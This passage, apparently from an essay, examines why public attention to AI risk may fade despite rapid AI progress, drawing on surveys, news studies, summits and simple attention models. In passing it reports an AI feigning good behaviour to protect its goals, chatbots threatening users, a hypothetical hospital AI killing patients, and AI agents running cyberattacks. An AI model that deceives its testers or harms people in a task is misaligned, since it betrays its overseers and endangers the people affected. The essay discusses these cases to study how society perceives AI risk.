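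People may also relax because they think experience has proved the warnings wrong. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose has said that people are starting to discount predictions of disaster "because systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Unlike habituation, this response requires reasoning, and the reasoning is partly sound. A model that millions of people have used without disaster is probably not catastrophic in ordinary use, but its safe use so far is much weaker evidence that a far more capable successor would be safe.

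### Armed robots and routine cyberattacks

The 2026 analysis that compared possible AI warning shots with Covid-19 uses the term "frog-boiling" for gradual acceptance of a new normal. The term comes from the popular but false story that a frog will stay in slowly heating water until it dies. Two of the analysis's criteria for an effective warning shot are meant to rule out such gradual acceptance.

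An event must be sudden, so that people experience it together as a single moment. It must also be unexpected, because someone who fully predicted it has no reason to change their mind when it happens. It probably has to lie well outside what people thought plausible, or they will dismiss it as bad luck or a one-off.

Armed robots are an example of how a series of startling steps can fail to meet the first criterion. Small drones have hunted people in Ukraine since 2024. Ukrainian forces have carried out assaults with robots alone, and Russian soldiers have surrendered to machines. In April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned systems, and its defence ministry counted nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first three months of the year. The press covered the robotic assaults largely as news about the defence industry, although science fiction writers have long treated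 such scenes as a turning point. Drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused outrage in the regions affected but no lasting response.

These events are some evidence against the idea that clear "firsts" will overcome a shifting baseline. Capturing a position without using soldiers is as definite an event as a lake failing to freeze, yet the reaction was mild. There may be other reasons for that, since most people were far away and many wanted Ukraine to win. According to the analysis, the reaction would probably be stronger if armed machines were ever used against a crowd at home, but gradual acceptance could weaken even that reaction.

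Cyberattacks do not easily meet either criterion. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, and in 2021 an attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States. Neither attack required a capable AI agent. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted an operation in which its own coding agent had carried out most of the work autonomously, and attackers also used AI agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies. If such attacks become steadily more frequent and harmful, there may never be one that stands out. Another attack would surprise few people, because experts, novelists and film-makers have been predicting them for years. To be unexpected, an attack would have to cause unusually severe harm or reveal a surprisingly powerful AI system.

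This is a problem for people who warn about AI, because the better they describe a future incident, the less it will surprise those who listened. But a warning can also help people interpret an incident, and many people will not have heard the warning.

### Does familiarity with AI calm people?

Surveys often find that people who use AI worry about it less. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reviewed earlier research and found that experience and knowledge generally went with more favourable attitudes. In the Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, a survey of more than 1,500 American workers, those who did not use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs in general, and 18 points more likely to call it a threat to their own careers. The group suggested that use might act as "exposure therapy" by showing people what AI still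 cannot do. But the survey questioned people only once, and those who already disliked AI may have avoided it.

Across age groups, however, more use goes with more worry. In *The people who use AI the most are also the most worried*, Olson (2026) reports that about 31 percent of Americans under 30 use a chatbot every day and 48 percent expect AI to harm society, a higher share than in any other age group. Olson thinks heavy users see both the benefits and the dangers first-hand. But his figures do not show that the individuals who use AI most are the most worried. Young people could be more worried than older people for other reasons, such as their job prospects, even if the heaviest users among them are the least worried.

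Changes over time are a better test. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023. It was still 52 percent in June 2026. The decline that the Center for Data Innovation predicted has not occurred, although chatbots have become ordinary tools at work.

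Overall concern has stayed level, but younger and older adults have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell in every survey after 2023, from 59 percent to 47 percent. The older group's decline is consistent with habituation, but daily chatbot use is much less common after 50, so personal familiarity is unlikely to explain it. The rise among younger adults is consistent with sensitisation, perhaps because AI threatens entry-level jobs.

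Americans also show little sign of having stopped noticing AI's progress. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that a majority, 63 percent according to Olson, thought AI was advancing too quickly. If people's baselines had kept up with AI, presumably fewer would say this.

A small study at Harvard comes closer to measuring how reactions change with exposure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked members of an audience how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, before and after an event on the subject. Estimates rose among 60 percent of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, 39 percent of the 31 who had known a moderate amount, and 22 percent of the 32 who had known a lot. The three groups had started with similar estimates, so earlier exposure had apparently made people less responsive without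 making them calmer or more afraid. They may have habituated, or they may have already heard the arguments. People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, and they were reacting to arguments, whereas the renewal argument depends on reactions to new AI systems.

This evidence counts against the idea that familiarity has already worn away concern about AI. It is weaker evidence about how people react to each new advance, because half the population could keep saying they are concerned even if hardly anyone reacted to the latest model.

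### The model with shrinking shocks

The model of renewed attention can include habituation. As before, attention halves every six months, so that about 0.707 of it survives from one quarterly shock to the next. Now suppose that each shock has only 0.8 of the effect of the last. The fourth adds 0.8³, or 0.512 units, and attention just after it is

0.512 + 0.707 × 0.64 + 0.707² × 0.8 + 0.707³ × 1 ≈ 1.72

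Attention peaks at this point. After that, people forget more between shocks than each new shock adds, and by the twelfth shock, less than three years after the first, attention has fallen to about 0.6.

Advances may also seem bigger as AI improves. If each one seems *g* times as large as the last, the effect of each shock is 0.8 × *g* times that of the one before. Attention eventually dies away if this product is below 1, levels off if it equals 1, and keeps growing if it is above 1. The last column of the table uses *g* = 1.3, which makes the product 1.04.

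| Shock | Time since the first | No habituation | Each shock 0.8 of the last | Same, but advances seem 30% larger each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4th | 9 months | 2.56 | 1.72 | 2.76 |
| 8th | 21 months | 3.20 | 1.13 | 3.92 |
| 12th | 33 months | 3.36 | 0.57 | 4.76 |

To cancel the habituation exactly, each advance would have to seem 25 percent larger than the last, or about 2.4 times as large after a year. This is difficult because the advances have to seem larger to the public, and a system that is twice as good at a specialised task may look the same to someone who uses AI to write emails. It is even harder if people judge each advance in proportion to what AI could already do. In that case, if AI doubles in ability every year, each doubling will seem no larger than the last.

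The factor of 0.8 is invented. A real one would vary between people and kinds of news, and would recover during a long gap between advances. But the conclusion that perceived growth must outpace habituation does not depend on the exact number.

### When jumps outrun adaptation

Defenders of the renewal argument can answer that AI moves too fast for people to get used to it. In Moore and colleagues' study, people's idea of normal weather was based on the weather of two to eight years earlier. If the same lag applied to AI, people in late 2026 would be comparing it with the systems of 2018 to 2024, and for much of that time most of them had never used a chatbot. The climate changes little over such a period, but AI has changed enormously, so people would still notice a large difference even if their baseline shifted quickly.

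Progress may also be uneven. After habituation, a strong and novel stimulus can restore people's reaction, such as an AI system suddenly doing something they thought impossible or causing a new kind of accident. Even someone who has ignored the last ten releases could react to that. If Amodei is right that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026, such jumps should become more common.

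This is the best reply to the habituation argument, and it makes a permanent loss of interest unlikely. But people may adjust to a tool they use every day much faster than to the weather, and they can habituate again after a jump restores their reaction. The reply also changes the renewal argument, because attention would then depend on occasional jumps, and laws and budgets could lapse in the quieter periods between them. A jump large enough to shock everyone might also come from a system so capable that governments had little time left to respond.

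## The argument that AI progress is hidden or seen as product news

People can get used to an advance only if they notice it. The public never hears about some advances and may see others as good news about a product.

These two effects compound. In the simple model of renewed attention, an advance comes every three months and attention halves every six. Suppose the public hears of every second advance and sees every second one of those as a danger. Shocks then come only once a year, and attention falls to a quarter of its peak between them. The long-run peak is 1/(1 − 1/4), or about 1.3, instead of 3.4, and attention falls to about 0.3 before each new shock.

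### Progress that few people can see

In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (*Time*, 2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that most people had lost sight of AI's progress. In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains. Other reports described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, and many articles declared that AI had hit a wall. On 20 December, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which set records on some of the hardest tests of the time, often by ten percentage points or more. Many mainstream news sites did not mention it in the following weeks. According to *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (Obsolete, 2025), a companion post in Lovely's newsletter, readers of *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *WIRED* and Bloomberg could find headlines the day after the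 announcement suggesting that AI was slowing down.

Lovely argues that progress was hidden because AI was improving at tasks most people never give it. On a test of repairing real software faults, the best score rose from 4.4 percent to about 72 percent in a year. Few readers repair software or do graduate-level science, so few could notice the improvement. But they could see that chatbots still miscounted the letters in "strawberry", and sceptics publicised such mistakes widely. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers, calls these failures "valleys" and argues that AI's potential to change society depends more on what it does best, because people can choose to use it for those tasks. Attackers can do the same, so a chatbot's obvious mistakes are poor evidence that AI is safe.

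The o3 episode is a slightly unfair example because OpenAI announced the model on the Friday before Christmas and did not release it until April, so reporters had nothing to try. Lovely did not count articles systematically, and he accepted that the stories about a slowdown contained important reporting. His article originally cited a study of materials scientists as evidence that AI was already speeding up research, but MIT later disowned the study and *Time* removed the reference. Still, the renewal argument assumes that news about AI roughly follows AI's progress, and for several weeks the news described a slowdown while AI was advancing.

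A year later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the same gap in his newsletter, *Import AI 438* (Clark, 2025). While his children slept, he used his company's coding agent to build a simulation of predators and prey. It took about five minutes, where the same task had once taken him several weeks. Then he walked around his town and saw no sign that anything had changed. He thought anyone with time and curiosity could shock themselves in this way, but that the advances were "mostly hidden" from most people. He expected that by the summer of 2026 many people who worked with the best systems would feel they lived in a parallel world.

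Clark argues that few people see first-hand what AI can do, because this requires access to a powerful system, enough curiosity to test it, the skill to turn that curiosity into a task, and free time. To illustrate with invented numbers, if half of all adults have access, a fifth of those are curious and skilled enough, and a quarter of those have the time, only one adult in 40 sees it first-hand. Those people, some of whom are journalists, may tell others. Clark's essay tries to do this, but it also gives a very favourable account of a product his company sells.

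Companies hide other advances on purpose, by testing their strongest models for months before releasing them or by never releasing them at all. If the public eventually hears of every advance, the delay doesn't change the long-run level of attention in the model, because the shocks are just as frequent. But people are always reacting to a weaker system than the strongest one that exists. At the pace AI improved in 2026, a six-month delay could leave the public and legislators well behind the underlying hazard.

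### Mathematical proofs and broken codes

By the autumn of 2026 AI's progress was much harder to miss. In October an OpenAI system refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems, and *The New York Times* covered it under the headline "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. People don't need to use a chatbot or understand the proof to see that AI solved a problem about prime numbers that had defeated mathematicians since 1859.

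But a proof doesn't look dangerous. A reader may conclude that AI is brilliant and feel proud, envious or bored. The novelty may also wear off. In a later issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 480*, Clark wrote that computers extending human knowledge was rapidly going "from remarkable to unremarkable".

Unlike the proofs, the cryptography findings of December were alarming. On 2 December three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography currently in use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the three bodies jointly reported no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI,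 Anthropic (2026) explained that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

ABC News covered this as general news in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is protected* (2026). Axios' *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's conflicting warnings rattled markets. Lovely's complaint of January 2025 does not fit this case, because an advance in a model that the public could not use, in a field that few people understand, reached ordinary readers within days of the first official warning.

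Yet the public heard about the findings only when the companies and the government chose to disclose them. The companies say they made the findings "in recent months" and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They have good reason to, since a full account would help attackers, but nobody outside can say how long the public went uninformed. The case for secrecy is stronger for more dangerous discoveries, so people may learn least about the advances most likely to cause alarm.

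Much of what people did learn was reassuring. The companies said in their joint statement that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and had always existed. The Rupture Brief and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, both repeated that last phrase in their headlines.

### Every AI advance has a seller

The company behind an AI advance usually wants customers and investors to hear about it. It chooses the day of the announcement, prepares a demonstration and offers an executive for interview. A reporter on deadline can easily turn this into an accurate story about a product. Nobody promotes an outbreak this way, even though drug makers earn money from vaccines, and any newspaper will report a rise in cases as bad news.

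Early news about AI was largely product news. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The products ranged from smartphones to running shoes. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly senior executives, six times as many as relied on government. The study concluded that such coverage presents AI as a private commercial matter and leaves little room for public action. This finding matters most for laws and budgets because someone who thinks of AI as a private company's product may dislike it, and even refuse to use it, without expecting the government to do anything.

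That study predates chatbots, and more recent evidence is mixed. CARMA, a firm that analyses media coverage for communications departments, studied 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 leading outlets across 37 markets. Its results support the idea that AI is product news. Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* reports that 57 percent of the coverage was optimistic and that commercial opportunity was the dominant theme, though caution was slowly growing. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* adds that the coverage was more about productivity than disruption or doom. ChatGPT alone featured in 36 percent of it. CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026), which covers another 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026, found a shift "from productivity tool to strategic infrastructure". If that is right,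 AI has begun to look less like an office product and more like something a country must own, which gives countries little reason to restrain it.

Academic studies of particular newspapers find more caution. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American dailies were mostly cautious in tone and wrote more about everyday uses and present effects than about speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors, which is fairly direct evidence that the choice of sources matters. Tech Policy Press found that 67 percent of the people quoted in *The New York Times*'s reporting on AI worked in the commercial technology industry. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, researchers who studied three newspapers found that all of them commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change,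 and warned against dismissing AI coverage as mere hype.

Caution in the news is not always caution about AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 12,924 English-language articles that 12 news organisations had published between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were about AI, and the other 4,000 served as a comparison. Two language models judged the tone of each article and the moral a reader might draw from it. North American articles about AI were far more likely to carry a cautionary moral than those from China, India and the Middle East. They were also more than twice as likely to be negative, but North American news on other subjects was unusually negative too:

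| Region | AI articles with a negative tone | Other articles with a negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. North American newspapers' coverage of AI was mostly as gloomy as their coverage of everything else, or slightly less so. An American reader who sees stories about AI alongside stories about crime, war and inflation may not find AI especially frightening.

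The news also covers many different AI risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model classed about two-thirds as describing some effect of AI, good or bad. Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common overall. Right-leaning American outlets gave most prominence to malicious use, while left-leaning outlets stressed social and economic harms. A reader could follow the news closely and become quite worried about AI without thinking much about humans losing control of it.

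None of these studies covers the autumn of 2026, and they measure what newspapers print, which is only loosely related to what readers feel. CARMA also surveyed about 6,300 people in 19 markets and found that in most of them, media coverage of AI was more positive than public opinion. This seriously weakens the claim that product news keeps people calm. A programmer who reads a cheerful article about software that writes software may well conclude that their job is at risk.

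### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also moved from treating AI mainly as a danger to treating it mainly as an opportunity, at least at the international summits that Britain began in November 2023. The first, at Bletchley Park, was called the AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, covered innovation and inclusion as well as safety, though leading companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

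In February 2025 France held the AI Action Summit in Paris. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Investment was a main theme. CFG counts over €200 billion in European plans announced around that time, including about €150 billion from private sources. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and Britain complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security. A year later India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, alongside a large trade exhibition. The summit's organisers concentrated on economic development and on spreading AI's benefits to more countries.

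Concern at the summits fell between Bletchley and New Delhi, even though AI became far more capable in that time and the renewal argument implies that concern should have risen. The decline fits Amodei's remark in January 2026 that the opportunities of AI were by then driving many political decisions.

Changes of host explain part of the shift. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France wanted investment for its own AI industry, and India spoke for countries that fear missing the benefits of AI more than they fear the most advanced models. Safety remained a concern, and new editions of the expert report on AI risks that governments commissioned at Bletchley, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared before both later summits. But within three years, a meeting about a hazard had become a place to attract investment, which seems unlikely to happen to a summit on Ebola.

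### When a danger is a reason to buy more AI

Even a frightening incident can increase demand for AI, so the 2026 analysis of AI warning shots includes "backlash" among its criteria. An incident meets this criterion if it makes people hostile to further AI development, but not if they conclude that they need more AI or need it sooner. The analysis, whose authors want a halt to the development of more capable AI, argues that without such hostility there will be no restraints strong enough to prevent a catastrophe.

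In cybersecurity, an incident can fail as a warning about AI because it also increases demand for AI. After a 2025 cyberattack in which Anthropic's coding agent did most of the work, the company publicly asked why anyone should keep developing such models. It answered that the abilities that help attackers also make the model crucial for defence. A hospital that has just read about AI-run attacks will probably find this persuasive, because attackers will keep using AI even if the hospital does not. A more frightening attack will make the hospital want to spend more on AI for defence.

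Military uses have a similar effect. Maven, an AI-supported system used by American forces, has an estimated 80,000 users. Image recognition made its targeting about ten times as fast, and language models brought a further fivefold increase. Ukraine's general staff credits robots with cutting its casualties by up to 30 percent. People who see robots protect soldiers are likely to want them for their own army. Earlier governments answered fear of nuclear weapons partly by promising a "peaceful atom", but the same AI model can be used as both a weapon and a peaceful product.

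The analysis had listed AI breaking widely used encryption as a possible warning shot, without assessing it. The findings of December 2026 are a mild version of that event. AI's involvement is clear because the companies announced it themselves, and the market reaction suggests that many people had not expected it. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI discourage a backlash. They point out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They ask everyone to join them in moving quickly to newer encryption standards based on different mathematics.

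This advice is hard to fault for encryption. The flaws were there already, someone else might have found them, and replacing the old methods protects people no matter who attacks, without requiring them to buy any AI. But the same reasoning doesn't apply to every danger from AI. Better defensive AI may reduce the danger of criminals using AI to find holes in software, but if the danger is that developers lose control of very capable systems, building more capable systems for defence makes it worse. A government could escape the cycle of panic and neglect by responding to each new incident with more money and staff, and still add to the hazard it most needs to reduce.

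According to the analysis, however, people might stop believing that AI can protect them from AI if AI-assisted attacks repeatedly disrupted daily life. Backlash may then come, but only after a great deal of harm.

### Warnings from the companies themselves

Unlike ordinary sellers, AI companies regularly publish evidence that their own products may be dangerous, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading developers publicly backed slower development. Commenting on a safety paper by Google DeepMind, another leading AI company, Clark asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that, as its cars became more capable, it could not rule out that they might start running over crowds of people (reproduced in Willison, 2025). No car maker would publish such a statement. This difference should count somewhat against the product-news argument, which treats the seller as a source of reassurance,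 because AI companies are also one of the main sources of alarm about AI.

Critics attribute AI companies' warnings to marketing or self-interest rather than sincere concern. Saying that a product is powerful enough to threaten humanity also advertises its power, and large companies can afford to comply with regulations that would ruin a small competitor. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules in its own favour, in response to an essay in which Clark had described AI as something to be afraid of. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation and Anthropic’s ‘good guy’ play isn’t changing that* takes the marketing view almost for granted and treats Anthropic's caution as brand positioning. Critics also point to safety commitments that companies have since dropped.

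The marketing explanation is most convincing for warnings that do the company no harm. A vague remark about extinction in an interview may attract more customers than it scares away. The explanation is less convincing for detailed reports of a model deceiving its testers, which can put off the businesses that a company most wants as customers. Support for slowing down is harder to judge. A slowdown would delay revenue for every developer, but it could also protect whoever is ahead when it starts, and a company that says it will slow down only if its rivals do has not yet given anything up. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the government's help but did not promise to slow down themselves. According to Clark, in *Import AI 467*, the signatories included chief scientists, co-founders and chief executives of AI companies, who would lose the most from a real slowdown but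 also gain the most from rules that suit them.

A warning can be both self-interested and true, but its effect on public attention depends as much on what people believe about the motive as on whether it is true. Someone who takes every warning for an advertisement will not be alarmed by the next one. Many people may not hear the warnings at all. In CARMA's articles from 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI received 33 percent of the coverage of AI leaders, while Amodei, who has warned more insistently, received 4 percent. The slowdown statements of 2026 probably changed this, but polls are better evidence than the statements themselves of whether anyone believed them.

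People with no AI model to sell can also raise the alarm. The same issue of Clark's newsletter describes a prototype computer virus, built largely by university researchers, that uses AI to break into computers and then runs its AI on their processors to find more targets. In December 2026, government agencies were the first to tell the public that AI had found weaknesses in the encryption it uses, three days before the companies confirmed it.

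## The argument that attention fades without visible harm

People who believe every warning about AI can still lose interest if AI never seems to hurt anyone. Suppose this made attention halve every month, instead of every six months, in the simple model of renewed attention. Only an eighth of it would then survive from one quarterly shock to the next. The long-run peak would fall from 3.4 to about 1.1, and attention just before each new shock would be about 0.14. New AI systems would still draw attention, but it would barely accumulate from one to the next.

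### What makes an outbreak alarming

Health authorities count the deaths from an outbreak and publish the totals, so anyone can see whether they are rising from week to week. The victims are identifiable people, and laboratory tests link them to the same pathogen. Most people can also imagine catching the disease themselves, on a bus or from a child at school.

AI harm is less alarming on each of these points. Nobody publishes a weekly total of people whom AI has hurt. Some victims are identifiable, such as teenagers whose parents have sued chatbot companies over their deaths, but a job applicant rejected by a program may never learn that a program made the decision. No laboratory test can show that AI caused a death, so lawyers can argue for years about how much a chatbot contributed. Many people use AI, but mostly for everyday tasks, which doesn't feel dangerous. The harm that most worries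 people such as Krueger, a catastrophe caused by AI that humans cannot control, has had no victims so far.

Real outbreaks are less clear-cut than this. People disputed whether Covid-19 had caused the deaths of patients who were already seriously ill, and scientists still disagree about how the virus first reached humans. But people could see that hospitals were full without settling either question.

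Disruption to daily life can alarm people even if nobody dies. The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid was more sophisticated than the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, but it drew little attention outside the security profession. The pipeline attack caused no physical damage, yet it led to queues at petrol stations, panic buying and White House involvement. The 2026 analysis of AI warning shots concludes that visible disruption matters more than technical sophistication. Distance may explain part of the difference in the American public's reaction, since the petrol shortages happened at home and the blackout, which lasted a few hours, happened abroad.

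### Near misses that people laugh at

Gwern (2024), in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, argues that a failed attempt by AI to do something dangerous will not frighten the public early, though some people expect it to. This is because such a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If a chatbot threatens a user, one person may see an early sign of AI that manipulates people, and another may see a minor bug. The event cannot settle the disagreement, because by Gwern's definition a warning shot does no harm, and people would call a harmful event a disaster instead. Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot therefore hasn't said what event would convince them.

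Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In 2023 it threatened to kill users or report them to the police, though it could do neither. People set its words to music and turned them into memes, while Microsoft kept adjusting the software. Similar personas were no longer a novelty when they later appeared in other companies' models, possibly because those models had learned from web pages about Sydney. Gwern compares the reaction to adults laughing at a small child who coldly threatens them. Adults laugh because they know that almost all children grow up to be normal, but they have no such assurance about AI.

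A long series of near misses can even reassure people. Some people argue that the Cold War's false alarms prove nuclear war was never likely, since none of them started one. Similarly, investigators of industrial accidents often find earlier faults that staff had learned to ignore because nothing bad had followed, a process called the normalisation of deviance.

Gwern defines a warning shot more narrowly than usual. Many people use the term to mean an event in which AI kills people, which would be much harder to laugh at. People also have to interpret any kind of evidence. A blood test result frightens only a patient who knows what it means, but patients can learn that. Gwern's argument therefore supports the view that people need preparation more than the view that they will never take a near miss seriously.

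### A disaster that people misunderstand

Even an AI disaster that killed thousands might not be a clear warning. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, argues that the default result would be "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy". Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most capable AI.

She imagines an AI that controls equipment in intensive-care units and decides that costs and suffering would be lower if the patients were dead. News of the deaths comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. Journalists write about the poor state of hospital technology. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Some even argue that the patients should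 not have been on life support. The next such event worries people less because they have heard similar stories before.

Elmore thinks a warning shot works only if it gives people information they already knew would confirm the danger, they can recognise it quickly, and it points to something they can do. ChatGPT met these conditions for her. She knew enough about linguistics to have firm views on what a machine would need to hold a conversation, so when she saw one do it, she quit her job in another field and, months later, founded PauseAI US. ChatGPT had not hurt anyone, so her experience counts against the idea that attention requires visible harm, although millions of other people saw the same thing and did not change careers.

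Elmore also thinks experts have wasted warnings. Before ChatGPT, she says, everyone in AI safety agreed that seeing an AI feign good behaviour to protect its own goals would be a reason to stop. When an experiment at Anthropic found something like this, they argued about whether it counted, and the public got used to the idea that chatbots lie. "Everyone" is probably an exaggeration. Researchers do have to argue about what an experiment means, but people who hear experts disagree have little reason to be alarmed.

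She proposes teaching people a general understanding of why AI is dangerous instead of specific scenarios. People could then recognise an incident that nobody had described to them, which partly solves the problem that a well-predicted incident surprises nobody. Her own organisation does this work, and she chose the details of the hospital story to make confusion likely. One reader of her post pointed to political science research on shocks that open brief opportunities for new policy. He thought ChatGPT had been such a shock, but that little of the policymaking that followed had lasted.

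### A pandemic that nobody could trace to AI

The 2026 analysis of AI warning shots has a related criterion called "attribution," which requires that people see the event as caused by AI and that AI's role be hard to deny. This perception matters more than whether AI was actually responsible.

If someone used AI to create a pandemic, everyone would see the harm, but they might well not know that AI had contributed. Scientists have not settled the origin of Covid-19, or even where the 1918 influenza began. If investigators did prove that someone had made a virus deliberately, they would still have to show that AI had made a real difference, and the virus itself might contain no sign of it. An AI company's records could supply the proof, but the company might not have kept them or might prefer to hide the misuse, in which case governments would respond to the disaster only as a pandemic.

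Something similar may already have happened on a small scale. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. The disruption was visible, but when the analysis appeared nobody had confirmed whether the attackers had used AI.

People can also blame AI for harm it did not cause, as Leicht expects them to do with unemployment. Such mistakes could increase alarm about AI, though the alarm might be about the wrong danger.

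### Many small harms

If a catastrophe built up from many small harms, it would be harder still to notice. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could destroy civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. The "decisive" hypothesis is that this happens abruptly, for example when a superintelligent system takes over. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. These disruptions include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, and they make one another worse. For example, a government that has lost the public's trust will find it harder to manage a cyberattack.

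Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience. Each year AI-related disruptions destroy 6 units and repairs restore 4. At first the society could easily survive a financial crisis that destroyed 40 units. After 30 years it has only 40 units left, and the same crisis uses them all up. The AI-related losses were the same every year, and most people would probably blame the financial crisis.

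On this account, the signal stays weak while the hazard grows. But societies may repair damage faster once it becomes serious, and with 6 units of repair a year instead of 4, resilience would not decline. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. If it is even partly right, though, everyday harms from AI are part of a catastrophic risk.

### Covid-19 had victims and still did not secure prevention

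Covid-19 had almost everything that makes an outbreak alarming. It killed millions of people, tests could identify the virus, and nearly everyone was at risk. Yet Congress never approved the $30 billion Biden proposed for preparedness.

*Pandemic apathy* describes this as puzzling, because the usual explanations for neglect, that a threat is hypothetical, gradual or long past, do not apply to the pandemic. The essay cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that the attacks of 11 September 2001 provoked a stronger response than climate change partly because people could put a face to the villain, Osama bin Laden. Covid-19 had no such villain. The essay also offers two guesses of its own: hunting terrorists was exciting whereas improving ventilation is dull, and people were so tired of the pandemic that they wanted to think about anything else, much as many in Britain feel about Brexit.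 One reader added that health authorities had lost public trust through the way they used their emergency powers.

None of these explanations is based on a test, but some would apply to AI too. Auditing AI companies, for example, is no more exciting than improving ventilation. But people could blame a specific person for harm from AI, such as a criminal who used it to hurt people or the head of a company whose model escaped control.

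If Anyone Builds It describes a less disruptive precaution that governments did not take, a ban on the riskiest gain-of-function research, in which laboratories make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Experts disagree about whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic, but even a small chance that it did would seem to justify banning these experiments, which few researchers conduct. In August 2025 gain-of-function research was continuing largely without restriction around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The pandemic may even have made a ban harder to achieve by making the subject partisan.

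Some people who worry about AI see the response to Covid-19 as a practice run that governments failed. Only a few researchers wanted to continue the dangerous virus experiments, whereas a huge industry wants to continue developing AI, so restraining AI looks hopeless to them. Others reply that Covid-19 is only one example and that governments can fail at one task while being competent at another. The United States did act after the attacks of 2001, but If Anyone Builds It notes that it also overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks but which some officials already wanted to remove. Visible harm gave power to people who already had a plan, whether or not the plan addressed the harm.

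### Acting before anyone is hurt

Governments have also acted on dangers that had not yet harmed anyone. Krueger's example is nuclear weapons, which governments feared before anyone had detonated one. But that fear was mostly confined to scientists and officials working in secret, and the wider public learned of the bomb from the destruction of Hiroshima. The example is therefore good evidence that leaders can take a danger seriously without seeing victims, but poor evidence about whether public attention can last without them.

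Two other cases are closer to ordinary prevention. Before 2000, governments and companies repaired software that stored years as two digits and might have failed when the century ended. The United States also searches for asteroids that could hit the Earth, though no asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history. Both efforts had advantages that AI safety lacks. The software problem had a fixed date, and each organisation could repair its own systems. Looking for asteroids is cheap and doesn't reduce any industry's profits. Slowing AI would cost some of the world's largest companies a great deal, so people trying to slow it may need more public pressure than asteroid researchers did.

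### The harms of 2025 and 2026

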